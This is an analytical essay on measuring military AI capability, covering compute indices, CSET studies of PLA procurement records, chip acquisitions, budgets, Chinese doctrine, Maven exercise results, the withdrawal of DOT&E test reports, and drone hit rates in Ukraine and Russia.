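In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. According to Feith, infrastructure matters because a country with more advanced chips can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems.

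The obvious objection is that Chinese labs have stayed close to American labs with far fewer resources. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI was 23 times larger in the United States than in China, and that the American lead was 39 points. That ratio excludes Chinese state money, which is harder to trace. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) answers that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run.

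Suppose the United States has 700 units of compute and China has 100, and each uses 70 to train its best model. If the two models are equally good, a comparison of leading models shows a tie. But the United States has 630 units left for experiments and for running its model, while China has 30, so the American advantage grows from seven to one in total compute to 21 to one in what remains after training. If a war required millions of AI agents to analyse intercepted messages, plan supply routes and search for software flaws, China would run short of compute long before the United States did.

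Many battlefield tasks need far less computing power than this, however. A small vision model that guides a drone during the last part of its flight might do 10 billion calculations for each image and process 30 images a second. It would then need 300 billion calculations a second, which a cheap phone chip can easily do. One H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion a second, enough for about 6,600 of these drones. Training the model on 100,000 pictures, showing it each one 300 times, would take one H100 little more than an hour, even at a tenth of its top speed. Any country that can buy or briefly borrow one such chip can therefore train the model, although collecting and labelling 100,000 useful pictures is much harder.

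The war in Ukraine supports this view. Russia and Ukraine have little advanced compute by American or Chinese standards, but both have more experience of drone warfare than any country with a lot of advanced compute.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly argues that analysts should look at whole economies, counting raw materials, energy, telecoms networks and the devices on which people use AI, as well as advanced chips and models. That would bring makers of gas turbines and older chips into the comparison. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) adds that shortages and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete in areas other than frontier AI. In 2025 China shipped 88.7% of the world's humanoid robots, according to its state institute. Factories that can build robots by the thousand may be a better sign of future drone strength than data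 centres.

Those who favor compute as a measure can reply that small models increasingly depend on large ones. A large model can label the 100,000 pictures, generate thousands more of launchers in snow, and write the drone's software. A side with plenty of compute could then send out a corrected model every night while its opponent took a week. This is plausible, but compute would help only a force that collects its drones' mistakes and can install the updates.

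Each position seems right for different operations. Compute should matter a great deal in cyber operations, intelligence analysis and weapons research, where running more copies of a large model gets more work done and the computers can be far from the fighting, but it should matter little in guiding a drone to a tank. An index has to give compute a single weight across all these uses, which is probably a better reason to distrust the total than any error in the data.

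### Power in computing operations

A more recent paper, *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), drops the broad index and suggests four measures of national power in agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue complex goals autonomously. One is the compute available to run agents, in zettaFLOPS (a zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion calculations a second). The other three count a country's frontier models in the newest generation, in the last three generations, and in all generations so far.

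The idea comes from air power, where analysts sort jet fighters into generations, and a small fifth-generation fleet should beat a larger second-generation one. A country that can build its own aircraft is also safer than one that has to buy them, so Clancy and Naugle add a measure of sovereignty, the share of a country's compute and models that it controls itself. A country that has 3 zettaFLOPS at home and rents 2 abroad has a compute sovereignty of 3/5, or 0.6.

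This approach accounts for rented chips better than the indices do. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger provides about 0.16 zettaFLOPS, and the million H100-equivalents that Chinese users reportedly rent abroad would provide about 2 zettaFLOPS. Both figures are for 8-bit calculations. An H100 does about half as many calculations with the more precise 16-bit numbers, so two countries with identical chips could report totals that differ by a factor of two unless they use the same number format.

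Counting models is harder to defend. Ten similar models from ten companies don't make a country ten times as strong as a rival with one. At the present rate of progress, most models from earlier generations are worth very little, whereas fighters stay in service for 30 years. The analogy with fighters also obscures force employment, which decides air battles too. Clancy and Naugle call their measures notional, and they assume that agentic AI will absorb all the earlier kinds, which would leave out the small vision model on a drone.

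No index includes a vulnerability that their paper raises. An agent has to run somewhere, just as an aircraft has to land somewhere, and an enemy can attack the site. They cite Iran's use of drones against data centres. Colossus 2 holds as much compute as 14 Horingers at a single site. It is far from any likely front, but an American ally whose one large data centre is within drone range might have a high score and still be unable to run its agents by the second day of a war.

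## Procurement records, budgets and doctrine

None of the national indices measures what an army has bought. But a unit that wants to buy software must describe it well enough for companies to bid, and analysts who collect thousands of these descriptions can learn what a military wants, whom it pays and roughly how much. Budgets and doctrine help show how important the purchases are and what the military plans to do with them.

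### What a purchase leaves on paper

A purchase usually starts with a request for proposals, which invites companies to bid. Suppose a Chinese naval unit asks for software that sorts sonar recordings into submarines, whales and cargo ships. The request is good evidence that the unit wants such software, and some evidence that it doesn't have it yet or dislikes its current version. A long list of requests can therefore indicate a military's weaknesses as easily as its strengths.

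Later documents support stronger conclusions:

| Document | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | A unit wanted the software and planned to pay for it | Whether any company could supply it |
| Award notice | A named company agreed to supply it, often at a stated price | Whether it arrived, and in what state |
| Delivery or acceptance record | The buyer received it and accepted it | Whether it works against an enemy, and whether sailors use it |

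Analysts outside China mostly have requests and award notices to work from. Classified purchases leave no public documents, and they probably include the most important systems, so the absence of a public contract is only weak evidence that the PLA lacks a system.

If the naval unit's request fails and the unit repeats it three months later, offering a higher price or accepting a higher error rate, companies probably couldn't meet the original terms.

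### Three studies of what the PLA buys

Much of the public work on these records comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. In 2021, CSET complained that most analyses of military AI had focused on what states hoped to do with it and said less about what they could already do. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) tried to correct this by examining contracts. They found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published between April and November 2020. They sorted the contracts by hand into seven kinds of application and had an AI research assistant check the sorting.

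Only about one record in 190 is relevant, so small filtering errors matter. A filter that wrongly accepted 1% of the other records would add about 660 irrelevant contracts to the 343 relevant ones.

The contracts included systems to identify undersea vehicles, track American warships and wargame operations against Taiwan, according to *Chinese Artificial Intelligence (AI) Efforts*, a DefenceTalk forum post that repeats the findings. Only 8% of the 273 suppliers were on American export-control or sanctions lists. CSET also released all 343 notices as *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, so readers could check the classifications.

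#### Who wins the contracts

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied the sellers in 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, which they found using keywords and a language model. Other language models then extracted the prices, bidders and winners, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" as anything that supports the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology, which is broad enough to include virtual-reality equipment and factory robots.

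At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked up the 338 that had won two or more and divided them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership. Nearly three-quarters were nontraditional vendors. These won 764 contracts, more than either other group.

Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, so established suppliers still lead, and many small companies share the remaining contracts. The small companies' participation looks like a success for military-civil fusion, but McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused this pattern. Some of the vendors almost certainly have ties to the state that they don't publicise.

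The prices are surprisingly low. The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. If China spent $300 billion a year on its military, this would be less than a thousandth of the total over the two years. Most of the PLA's AI spending probably goes through classified contracts or is included in ordinary weapons programmes, where a drone's software, for example, doesn't get a separate notice. It is much less likely that the PLA is buying very little AI.

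The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16%. The rise might reflect more buying or merely more publishing, and the study has no complete figures for the first four months of 2023, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

#### The wish list

The third study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), collected more than 9,000 procurement requests from the same two years, using the same method to decide which were AI-related. A language model translated the requests, and the researchers read a large subset, consulting the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots and vehicles to later studies.

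Many of the requests were very specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for cameras that could identify a person from the side of the face with up to 97% accuracy. Others were for deepfakes, tools to interfere with satellite signals, and software that scans news and social media to predict unrest.

In several requests, the PLA sought to map underwater noise and salinity and to predict water temperature, all of which affect sonar's detection range. Nobody outside the PLA knows whether these projects work, but if they do, they could reduce the share of American submarines that reach a firing position off Taiwan, which was one of the hardest numbers to forecast in the earlier example.

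Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues therefore think the PLA is experimenting widely and expects some projects to fail. They found no requests for major weapons. Many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies even though the PLA wants ideas from new companies.

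The study doesn't count requests by task, because some were too vague and others covered several tasks. Its finding that the PLA particularly emphasises countering American strengths at sea and in space therefore rests on the researchers' judgement from reading many documents. This finding is also harder to check than the 2021 findings, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers left out references to individual documents due to their sensitivity.

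One purchase can account for several of the PLA's 9,000 requests, because it can produce a notice of intent, an open tender and a repeat of the tender after the first one fails. Companies won some of the late 2024 contracts in 2025, and the PLA may not publish every award. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests gives about a third, but for these reasons that figure is not the share of its requests that the PLA filled. To find that share, an analyst would have to follow individual requests to their awards and then find out what arrived.

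All three studies also describe only one side, Red in Bracken's terms. A net assessment would require applying the same filter and definition of AI to American contracts.

### Chips and language models

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, announced a study in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The study covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name a specific chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 of them, more than any other chip. The United States banned its sale to China in October 2022, but the count covers the whole period, including any requests from before the ban.

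Whether the PLA was "acquiring" the chips is less certain than the title suggests. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* uses the same records to describe what the PLA "sought", which is the safer word because WireScreen itself reports failed tenders and shortages. At least one request did lead to an award, a contract worth about $55 million from the National University of Defense Technology for a cluster of 474 computing nodes. That is about a tenth of the total value of all the priced awards in CSET's 2025 study, so a single large contract can matter more than hundreds of small ones.

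Knowing who bought a chip is not enough to determine its use. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches missiles and military aircraft, paid about $123,000 in October for two Nvidia H200 chips for its management school. The university's cybersecurity school had also rented servers with eight H200s each to fine-tune AI models. The fine-tuning may be closer to military work, but the contracts don't identify whose work it is.

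Baptista writes that Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner. If buyers follow the rule, an award for banned chips is some evidence that the supplier could supply them, but not proof that it did.

Rented computing is even harder to trace. A PLA logistics force signed a deal worth about $2.8 million for computing time from a commercial company, so the chips stay in the company's data centre and are never delivered to the PLA. Unlike the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, these would probably remain available in a war.

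Nvidia has responded that the quantities of chips involved are trivial. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* quotes a company spokesperson, via the *New York Times*, as saying that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips. This is a good argument against the claim that the PLA is training its own frontier model, but running a trained model takes far fewer chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to use with two Chinese models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes per parameter, that model takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can just about hold the model and 16 could run several copies, which is enough for a laboratory but not for use across an army.

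#### Borrowing a civilian model

McFaul and Bresnick, who have read hundreds of requests for American-designed hardware, describe the laboratory's request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They also describe PLA requests involving commercial language models. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek's models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles.

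Counts of such requests differ between searches. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents in six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. A Reuters review carried by BusinessWorld found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. Reuters could not verify all of the documents Jamestown reported.

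*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two committees of the House of Representatives, which found that by November 2026 the PLA had also explored using models from Moonshot AI and MiniMax on isolated networks to write software and run agents. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had also visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another AI developer, several times. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed, so the visits are weaker evidence than a request would be.

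The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, and the committees' chairmen want to restrict such use in federal work. McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter limits on chip exports. Both groups therefore had a reason to pick out the most alarming examples, though that doesn't make the documents false. McFaul and Bresnick also say they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips.

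Procurement records probably undercount the use of language models. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so an officer with a suitable computer can download and run one without a contract. The records do show where a unit paid someone to connect a model to its own data and equipment. That takes more effort than a download, so these contracts are probably better evidence of serious use than download counts.

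Both sides of the export-control debate can cite the chip records. Repeated requests for banned chips show that the PLA still wants them, and may also show that it has trouble getting enough. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) quotes a congressional commission that found both that China was trying to evade the controls and that the resulting gap in compute was "substantial".

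### Budgets

Spending should be a good check on these records, because a military that cares about AI will pay for it. But American spending on AI is hard to total. When the Air Force buys an autonomous aircraft, the software that flies it is seldom a separate budget item, and classified programmes don't appear at all. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had counted at least 685 unclassified AI projects.

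Official totals for military AI spending depend on the definition used. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025. For 2026, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, which had its own budget heading for the first time. The two figures count different things, so they don't show a sevenfold increase in one year. Of the $13.4 billion, about $9.4 billion was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, including their airframes and engines. Only about $200 million was for AI and automation technology alone, so an analyst could honestly quote either that figure or the full $13.4 billion.

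These budget figures are also requests, so they have the same weakness as a request for proposals. Congress may approve more or less than the Pentagon asks for, and the services may take years to spend the money.

For China the problem is worse, because its published defence budget has no line for AI. State-owned companies, universities and local governments pay for some of the research, and outsiders can't tell how much of it the PLA uses. iGuRu's *China invests heavily in military artificial intelligence* reports that the 2021 CSET study found that the PLA appeared to spend about as much on AI as the American military. This suggests a rough order of magnitude, but a comparison needs the same definition of AI spending for both countries, and the American figures for 2026 differ by a factor of 67 depending on what they include.

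Equal spending wouldn't mean equal effort, because wages differ between countries. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year in Virginia and $50,000 in Xi'an, the average Chinese contract in CSET's study would pay for about five years of an engineer's work in Xi'an and little more than one in Virginia. Budgets are more useful for following one country over time, if its officials keep the definition of AI spending fixed. For the United States, an analyst could track the $1.2 billion in the 2026 budget request for software and connecting autonomous systems, which is more closely related to AI than spending on airframes is.

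### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanisation, which gave it modern vehicles and weapons; "informatization", which connected them through networks; and "intelligentization", which uses AI and related technologies to sense, decide and strike faster. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up this third phase. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on China, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, China expects "the next revolution in military affairs" to come when armed forces adopt intelligentization.

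Two related concepts explain what the PLA wants from AI. "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an opponent by hitting the parts that hold its forces together, such as sensors, communications and headquarters. In "multi-domain precision warfare", AI helps find those weak points. A military that fights this way needs to combine huge amounts of data quickly, and many of the requests in the wish list serve this purpose.

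The match between doctrine and requests is good evidence that Chinese officers take the doctrine seriously, but the study's design accounts for part of the match. Probasco and colleagues chose to examine command, intelligence and targeting, which the Pentagon already links to multi-domain precision warfare. A fairer test would check whether the doctrine predicts which kinds of request are common among all 9,000.

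The doctrine is vague beyond these broad ideas. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and that it deliberately keeps the definition loose. Foreign analysts therefore rely on journal articles by Chinese officers and academics, whose ideas may never become policy.

Organisational changes take more effort than publishing articles and are easier to observe. The PLA's 2015 reforms created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare. In 2024, the PLA split it into separate forces for space, cyberspace and information support. Chinese leaders evidently thought the first arrangement could be improved, but outsiders can't tell whether the new one works better.

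### What Chinese experts say is wrong

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics outside the PLA 12. Many of the writers thought China was behind the United States.

Some of their worries would be familiar in the Pentagon. They doubted that networks would survive a cyber attack, that units could keep communicating in a major war, and that commanders could trust the software. They also raised problems that may be more serious for the PLA, including poor military data, a lack of high-end sensors and weak testing.

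These articles may both exaggerate and understate the problems. Writers who criticise the PLA risk their careers, so Bresnick counted a recommendation to develop something as evidence of a shortcoming. This inference is sensible but sometimes wrong, because an engineer can recommend better sensors when the present ones are already good. Censorship has the opposite effect because it removes the harshest criticism. The articles are also at least four years old and do not account for the capabilities of DeepSeek's models.

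Still, the complaints fit the PLA's later requests to companies rather well. Writers worried in 2020 to 2022 about data, sensors and network security, and in 2023 and 2024 the PLA asked companies for tools to combine data, improve sensors and protect networks. The two kinds of document had different purposes, so together they are better evidence of these weaknesses than either would be alone. The requests also suggest that the PLA is trying to fix them.

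Agreement between Chinese and American experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read each other's work. Heginbotham (2021), in *Chinese Views of the Military Balance in the Western Pacific*, found that Chinese analysts broadly share the Western view that the gap has narrowed, that the PLA still lags in training and in getting its services to fight together, and that it grows weaker with distance from the mainland. But many of them had read Western studies, and a Chinese institute published an unauthorised translation of more than 500 pages of RAND's scorecard. American analysts also quote Chinese publications, so an American judgement repeated in a Chinese study can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

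#### An army built for the Party

Timothy Heath, a RAND researcher, goes further than most of the Chinese critics. In a January 2025 paper, *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, he argues that the PLA exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power and that preparing for war comes second. Political officers share command with military officers, and political study can take up to 40% of training time. On this view, advanced weapons raise the Party's prestige whether or not the troops could use them well in a war.

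If Heath is right that China's weakness lies in force employment, a count of AI contracts could badly overstate Chinese strength, because software contracts wouldn't reveal that weakness. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA wants AI to support decisions partly because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgement. The software might help a mediocre officer, but it could also make the officer less willing to act when the network fails.

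The case against Heath's argument is also strong. The Soviet army had political commissars and still defeated Germany. Officials who wanted only prestige would have little reason to order maps of underwater salinity, which have little display value. The Pentagon's 2025 report, according to The Washington Times (2025), found that Beijing wants its forces ready by the end of 2027 to win a war over Taiwan. The PLA may miss that goal, but the goal is hard to reconcile with the claim that it doesn't prepare for war. Heath's argument seems more convincing as a warning about how well the PLA would fight than as a forecast that it won't fight.

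### Plans, hopes and signals

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the American military that aims at an "AI-first" force. It sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including Swarm Forge, which tests new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents to help manage battles. It also gives officials 180 days to add terms allowing "any lawful use" to AI contracts. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic the next month was about such terms.

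This is more a management plan than a doctrine. It covers what officials should build and how fast, but not how a captain should fight with the result. Its deadlines make it easier to check than most Chinese writing on intelligentization, because anyone with access to the department can see whether a new commercial model reached users within the promised 30 days.

Some analysts take doctrine seriously because it determines what officers learn. Between the world wars, the French army taught "methodical battle", in which headquarters planned each step and units waited for orders before the next. In 1940 many French units fought this way, and the Germans advanced faster than orders could reach those units. An analyst could have learned of this dependence on orders from French manuals but not from a count of tanks.

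Sceptics reply that much military writing is aspirational or meant to send a message. Heginbotham observes that Xi's criticism of the PLA may be partly a way to browbeat it into accepting reform, and that leaders' statements may be meant to exhort as much as to analyse. Displays of equipment raise the same doubt. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a September 2025 parade in Beijing that centred on uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft. Foreign observers could see the vehicles but not what their software could do.

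Doctrine can correctly predict how war will change even if another country masters the change first. Around 1980, Soviet officers under Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, wrote that sensors, computers and accurate long-range weapons would soon work together as one system and transform war. They were largely correct, but the Soviet Union lacked the electronics to build much of this system, and the United States used an early version in Iraq in 1991.

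The French army was already practising what its manuals described, while the Soviet articles described what officers hoped to have. An assessor should therefore give doctrine more weight when units train by it. For the PLA, this would mean looking for exercises in which officers have to act on the software's advice and keep going after losing their network halfway through.

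## Tests and combat use of fielded systems

Performance in use is the most direct evidence about military AI. A contract can show that a navy bought software for finding submarines, and a manual can show how its crews should use it, but only use at sea shows whether they find any. This evidence comes from the last two of the five links between inputs and effect, so an assessor has to guess less about failures that could prevent the effect.

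Good evidence from tests and combat is scarce. Armed forces classify most results so that opponents can't learn what to attack, and the results they do release tend to be successes. Many of the published figures come from officials seeking funding or companies trying to sell their products.

A figure's usefulness also depends on who chose the conditions it was measured under. The Defense Science Board (2024), a Pentagon advisory body, distinguishes developmental testing, which checks that a system meets its design requirements, from operational testing, which checks that it meets its "operational intent". Demonstrations, exercises and combat differ from both kinds of testing.

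| Kind of evidence | Who chooses the conditions | What a good result supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | The developer or sponsor | The system can do the task at least once |
| Developmental test | Engineers | It meets its specification |
| Operational test | Testers, ideally independent ones, using ordinary troops | Troops can do their job with it in realistic conditions |
| Exercise | The unit in training | It fits into a unit's work |
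| Combat | Partly the enemy | It works against this enemy, for now |

Combat is the hardest test of a fielded system, but it is not controlled. Forces cannot fight the same battle both with and without the software, and the weather, crews and enemy change from week to week.

### Maven in exercises

Project Maven, probably the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began with a demonstration. According to Lawfare, its organisers paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, who approved the project in April 2017.

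Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, built on software from Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that computer vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user picks a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one program. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

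OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. The software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Because an old tank on an army base is easy to identify, the exercise mainly tested whether the system could pass a target from the image software to the launcher.

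The most quoted figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets during the American invasion of Iraq.

This compares an exercise with a war. The cell in Iraq faced an enemy who moved and hid, while Scarlet Dragon ended with live fire at practice targets. The two were also about 20 years apart, and satellites and communications had improved a great deal, so AI doesn't explain the whole difference. Probasco doesn't specify which measure of performance the corps matched. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, many of whom had helped to build the system, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The team set out to explain how the Army developed the software,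 not to evaluate it. Even if the true saving were only ten to one, it would be very large. In a fair test, two similar cells would work on the same targets, and only one would have Maven.

Army leaders hope that units will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour, a goal that people sometimes repeat as an achievement. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

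Speed should be reported together with accuracy. In test results published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's human analysts. Its training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. The software has changed a lot since then. During the exercises, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made one algorithm less accurate, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Exercises are useful for finding and fixing such faults because soldiers and developers are in the same place.

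Other speed claims are harder to check. Osborn (2026) reports on Air Force experiments under a headline about AI cutting a targeting task from ten minutes to ten seconds. A speaker involved in the experiments says that all of the hypotheses proved true, with varying levels of improvement. The Air Force both designed and judged the experiments, and because every hypothesis succeeded, some may have been easy to confirm. CSIS repeats an anonymous official's estimate that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Multiplied, the two estimates imply a fiftyfold gain, but nobody can test that number without a defined task.

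The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* concedes that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. Even a willing tester would struggle to cover every condition, because no test range can offer every season, camera and paint scheme.

### The end of public test reports

Terrill reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon had taken down the public reports of its independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included rifles jamming in Vietnam. POGO, a watchdog group, found that on July 30 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports. Readers now need an identity card that the department issues to its staff and some contractors. An official said adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles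 of American weaknesses.

Taking down the old reports does little to address that reasonable worry, because any opponent had years to copy them. On August 17, POGO found many of the files still at their old addresses, and it has put up its own archive. The loss of future results matters more. In a letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) points out that the law requires an unclassified version of each report and asks the Pentagon to resume publication.

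FlightGlobal, citing the office's reporting on fiscal year 2025, wrote that only one of three tests of the AARGM-ER, a missile that homes in on enemy radars, had succeeded. According to the same article, the main operational tests would come only after the Navy had declared the missile ready for initial use. Three tests are too few to estimate a success rate, but outsiders would be unlikely to learn of the two failures from a manufacturer's press release. According to Babel, which cites Bloomberg, the office's reports and the yearly assessments by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) were the main open sources on major American weapons programmes.

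They were less informative about AI. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), released in March, has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes. That same month the Pentagon ordered Maven to become a "program of record", with a lasting place in the budget. That status might eventually have led to an independent test with a public summary, but the public probably won't see one now.

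The office also has fewer people to run such a test. The Warren letter, citing GAO, reports that its authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30 and the programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, which raised the number of programmes per position from about two to nearly six. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff say this raises the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also fear that the services could avoid some operational tests by using a fast purchasing route called the middle tier. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route.

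The public will still hear about American successes through speeches and testimony, but it will hear about failures less often. Comparisons based on public sources will therefore tend to overrate American weapons more than they did before, and assessors should allow for that.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine provides the largest body of combat evidence, but most of it concerns drones in general. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, September 2026) attributes that figure to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, who has long championed drones and was calling for an "Army of Robots". Drones also film their own strikes, which makes those strikes easier to count than artillery hits. Most drones use little or no AI. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that both sides were making only limited AI adaptations, such as lock-on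 software for the last part of the flight.

The usual estimate of what autonomous navigation software adds comes from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which puts the success rate at about 10 to 20% for ordinary drones and about 70 to 80% for drones with the software. The software gets drones through jamming and makes up for a nervous or inexperienced pilot.

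CSIS describes drones with a hit rate of 70 to 80% as three to four times more likely to succeed. That is right if the starting rate is 20%, but from 10% the gain would be seven or eightfold. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, citing Reuters, reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official said in 2024 that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to between 30 and 50%. A rate of 70 to 80% is about 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as that. The lower and higher starting rates could both be accurate for different units, months and levels of jamming.

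To use the estimate, an assessor would need to know how many flights it covers, who flew them and what counted as a success. CSIS notes that the precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces may accept a hit within a "reasonable radius". The comparison overstates the software's effect if the best crews received the new drones first, and understates it if commanders saved the drones for the most heavily jammed places.

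The early sample was also small. Breaking Defense (2025) put the number of AI-guided drones at about 10,000, or 0.5% of Ukraine's purchases, and reported an estimate that the military wanted to raise the share to half in 2025. The article expected "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". Hit rates alone can't produce that. If half of a fixed number of drones became four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise by a factor of 2.5:

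(0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 1) = 2.5

To get twelve times the hits, Ukraine would also have to fly nearly five times as many drones.

Success rates also depend on the target. CSIS reports that software could recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that kilometre in 36 seconds, and a truck at half the speed moves 500 metres in that time. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, which looked ahead to 2027, said that the drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks. A success rate from attacks on parked vehicles and trenches would be a poor guide to how well the drones would perform against a convoy.

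#### A cable instead of an algorithm

Optical fibre is also a cheap alternative to AI for protecting drones from jamming in Ukraine. Some drones trail a thin fibre back to the pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%.

This changes the comparison an assessor should make. Suppose that under heavy jamming a radio drone hits its target 15% of the time, a fibre-optic one 60% and an AI-guided one 75%. The AI-guided drone hits five times as often as the radio drone but only a quarter more often than the fibre-optic one. In this invented example, most of AI's advantage over radio comes from not depending on a radio link. AI would still be worth having for longer flights, because cables limit range and can snag.

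#### The Lancet figures

The most detailed public numbers on Russian systems are for the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target, then dives into it). *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, August 2026), an article in a US Army War College journal, cites open-source trackers that documented about 2,800 Lancet strikes through mid-2024. Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7%. Each Lancet cost $30,000 to $35,000, while the guns, radars and air-defence launchers it attacked often cost millions.

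The 2,800 strikes are those that left a public trace, usually a video, and crews have more reason to publish a hit than a miss. If Russia had launched 5,000 Lancets and half had missed, there would have been 2,500 hits and 2,500 misses. If 80% of the hits and 23% of the misses became public, trackers would have 2,000 hits and 575 misses, a hit rate of 77.7%. The published rate therefore can't rule out a true rate of 50%, though the true rate may be higher. A hit can also damage a vehicle without destroying it, or land on a decoy.

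The figures also don't isolate the effect of AI. Ruzic writes that Lancets used smuggled Western parts, including small Nvidia computers for autonomous targeting, but gives no separate hit rates for Lancets with and without these computers. The results also depend heavily on finding the target. For example, reconnaissance drones sent the coordinates for a Lancet strike that destroyed a German-made anti-aircraft gun in January 2026.

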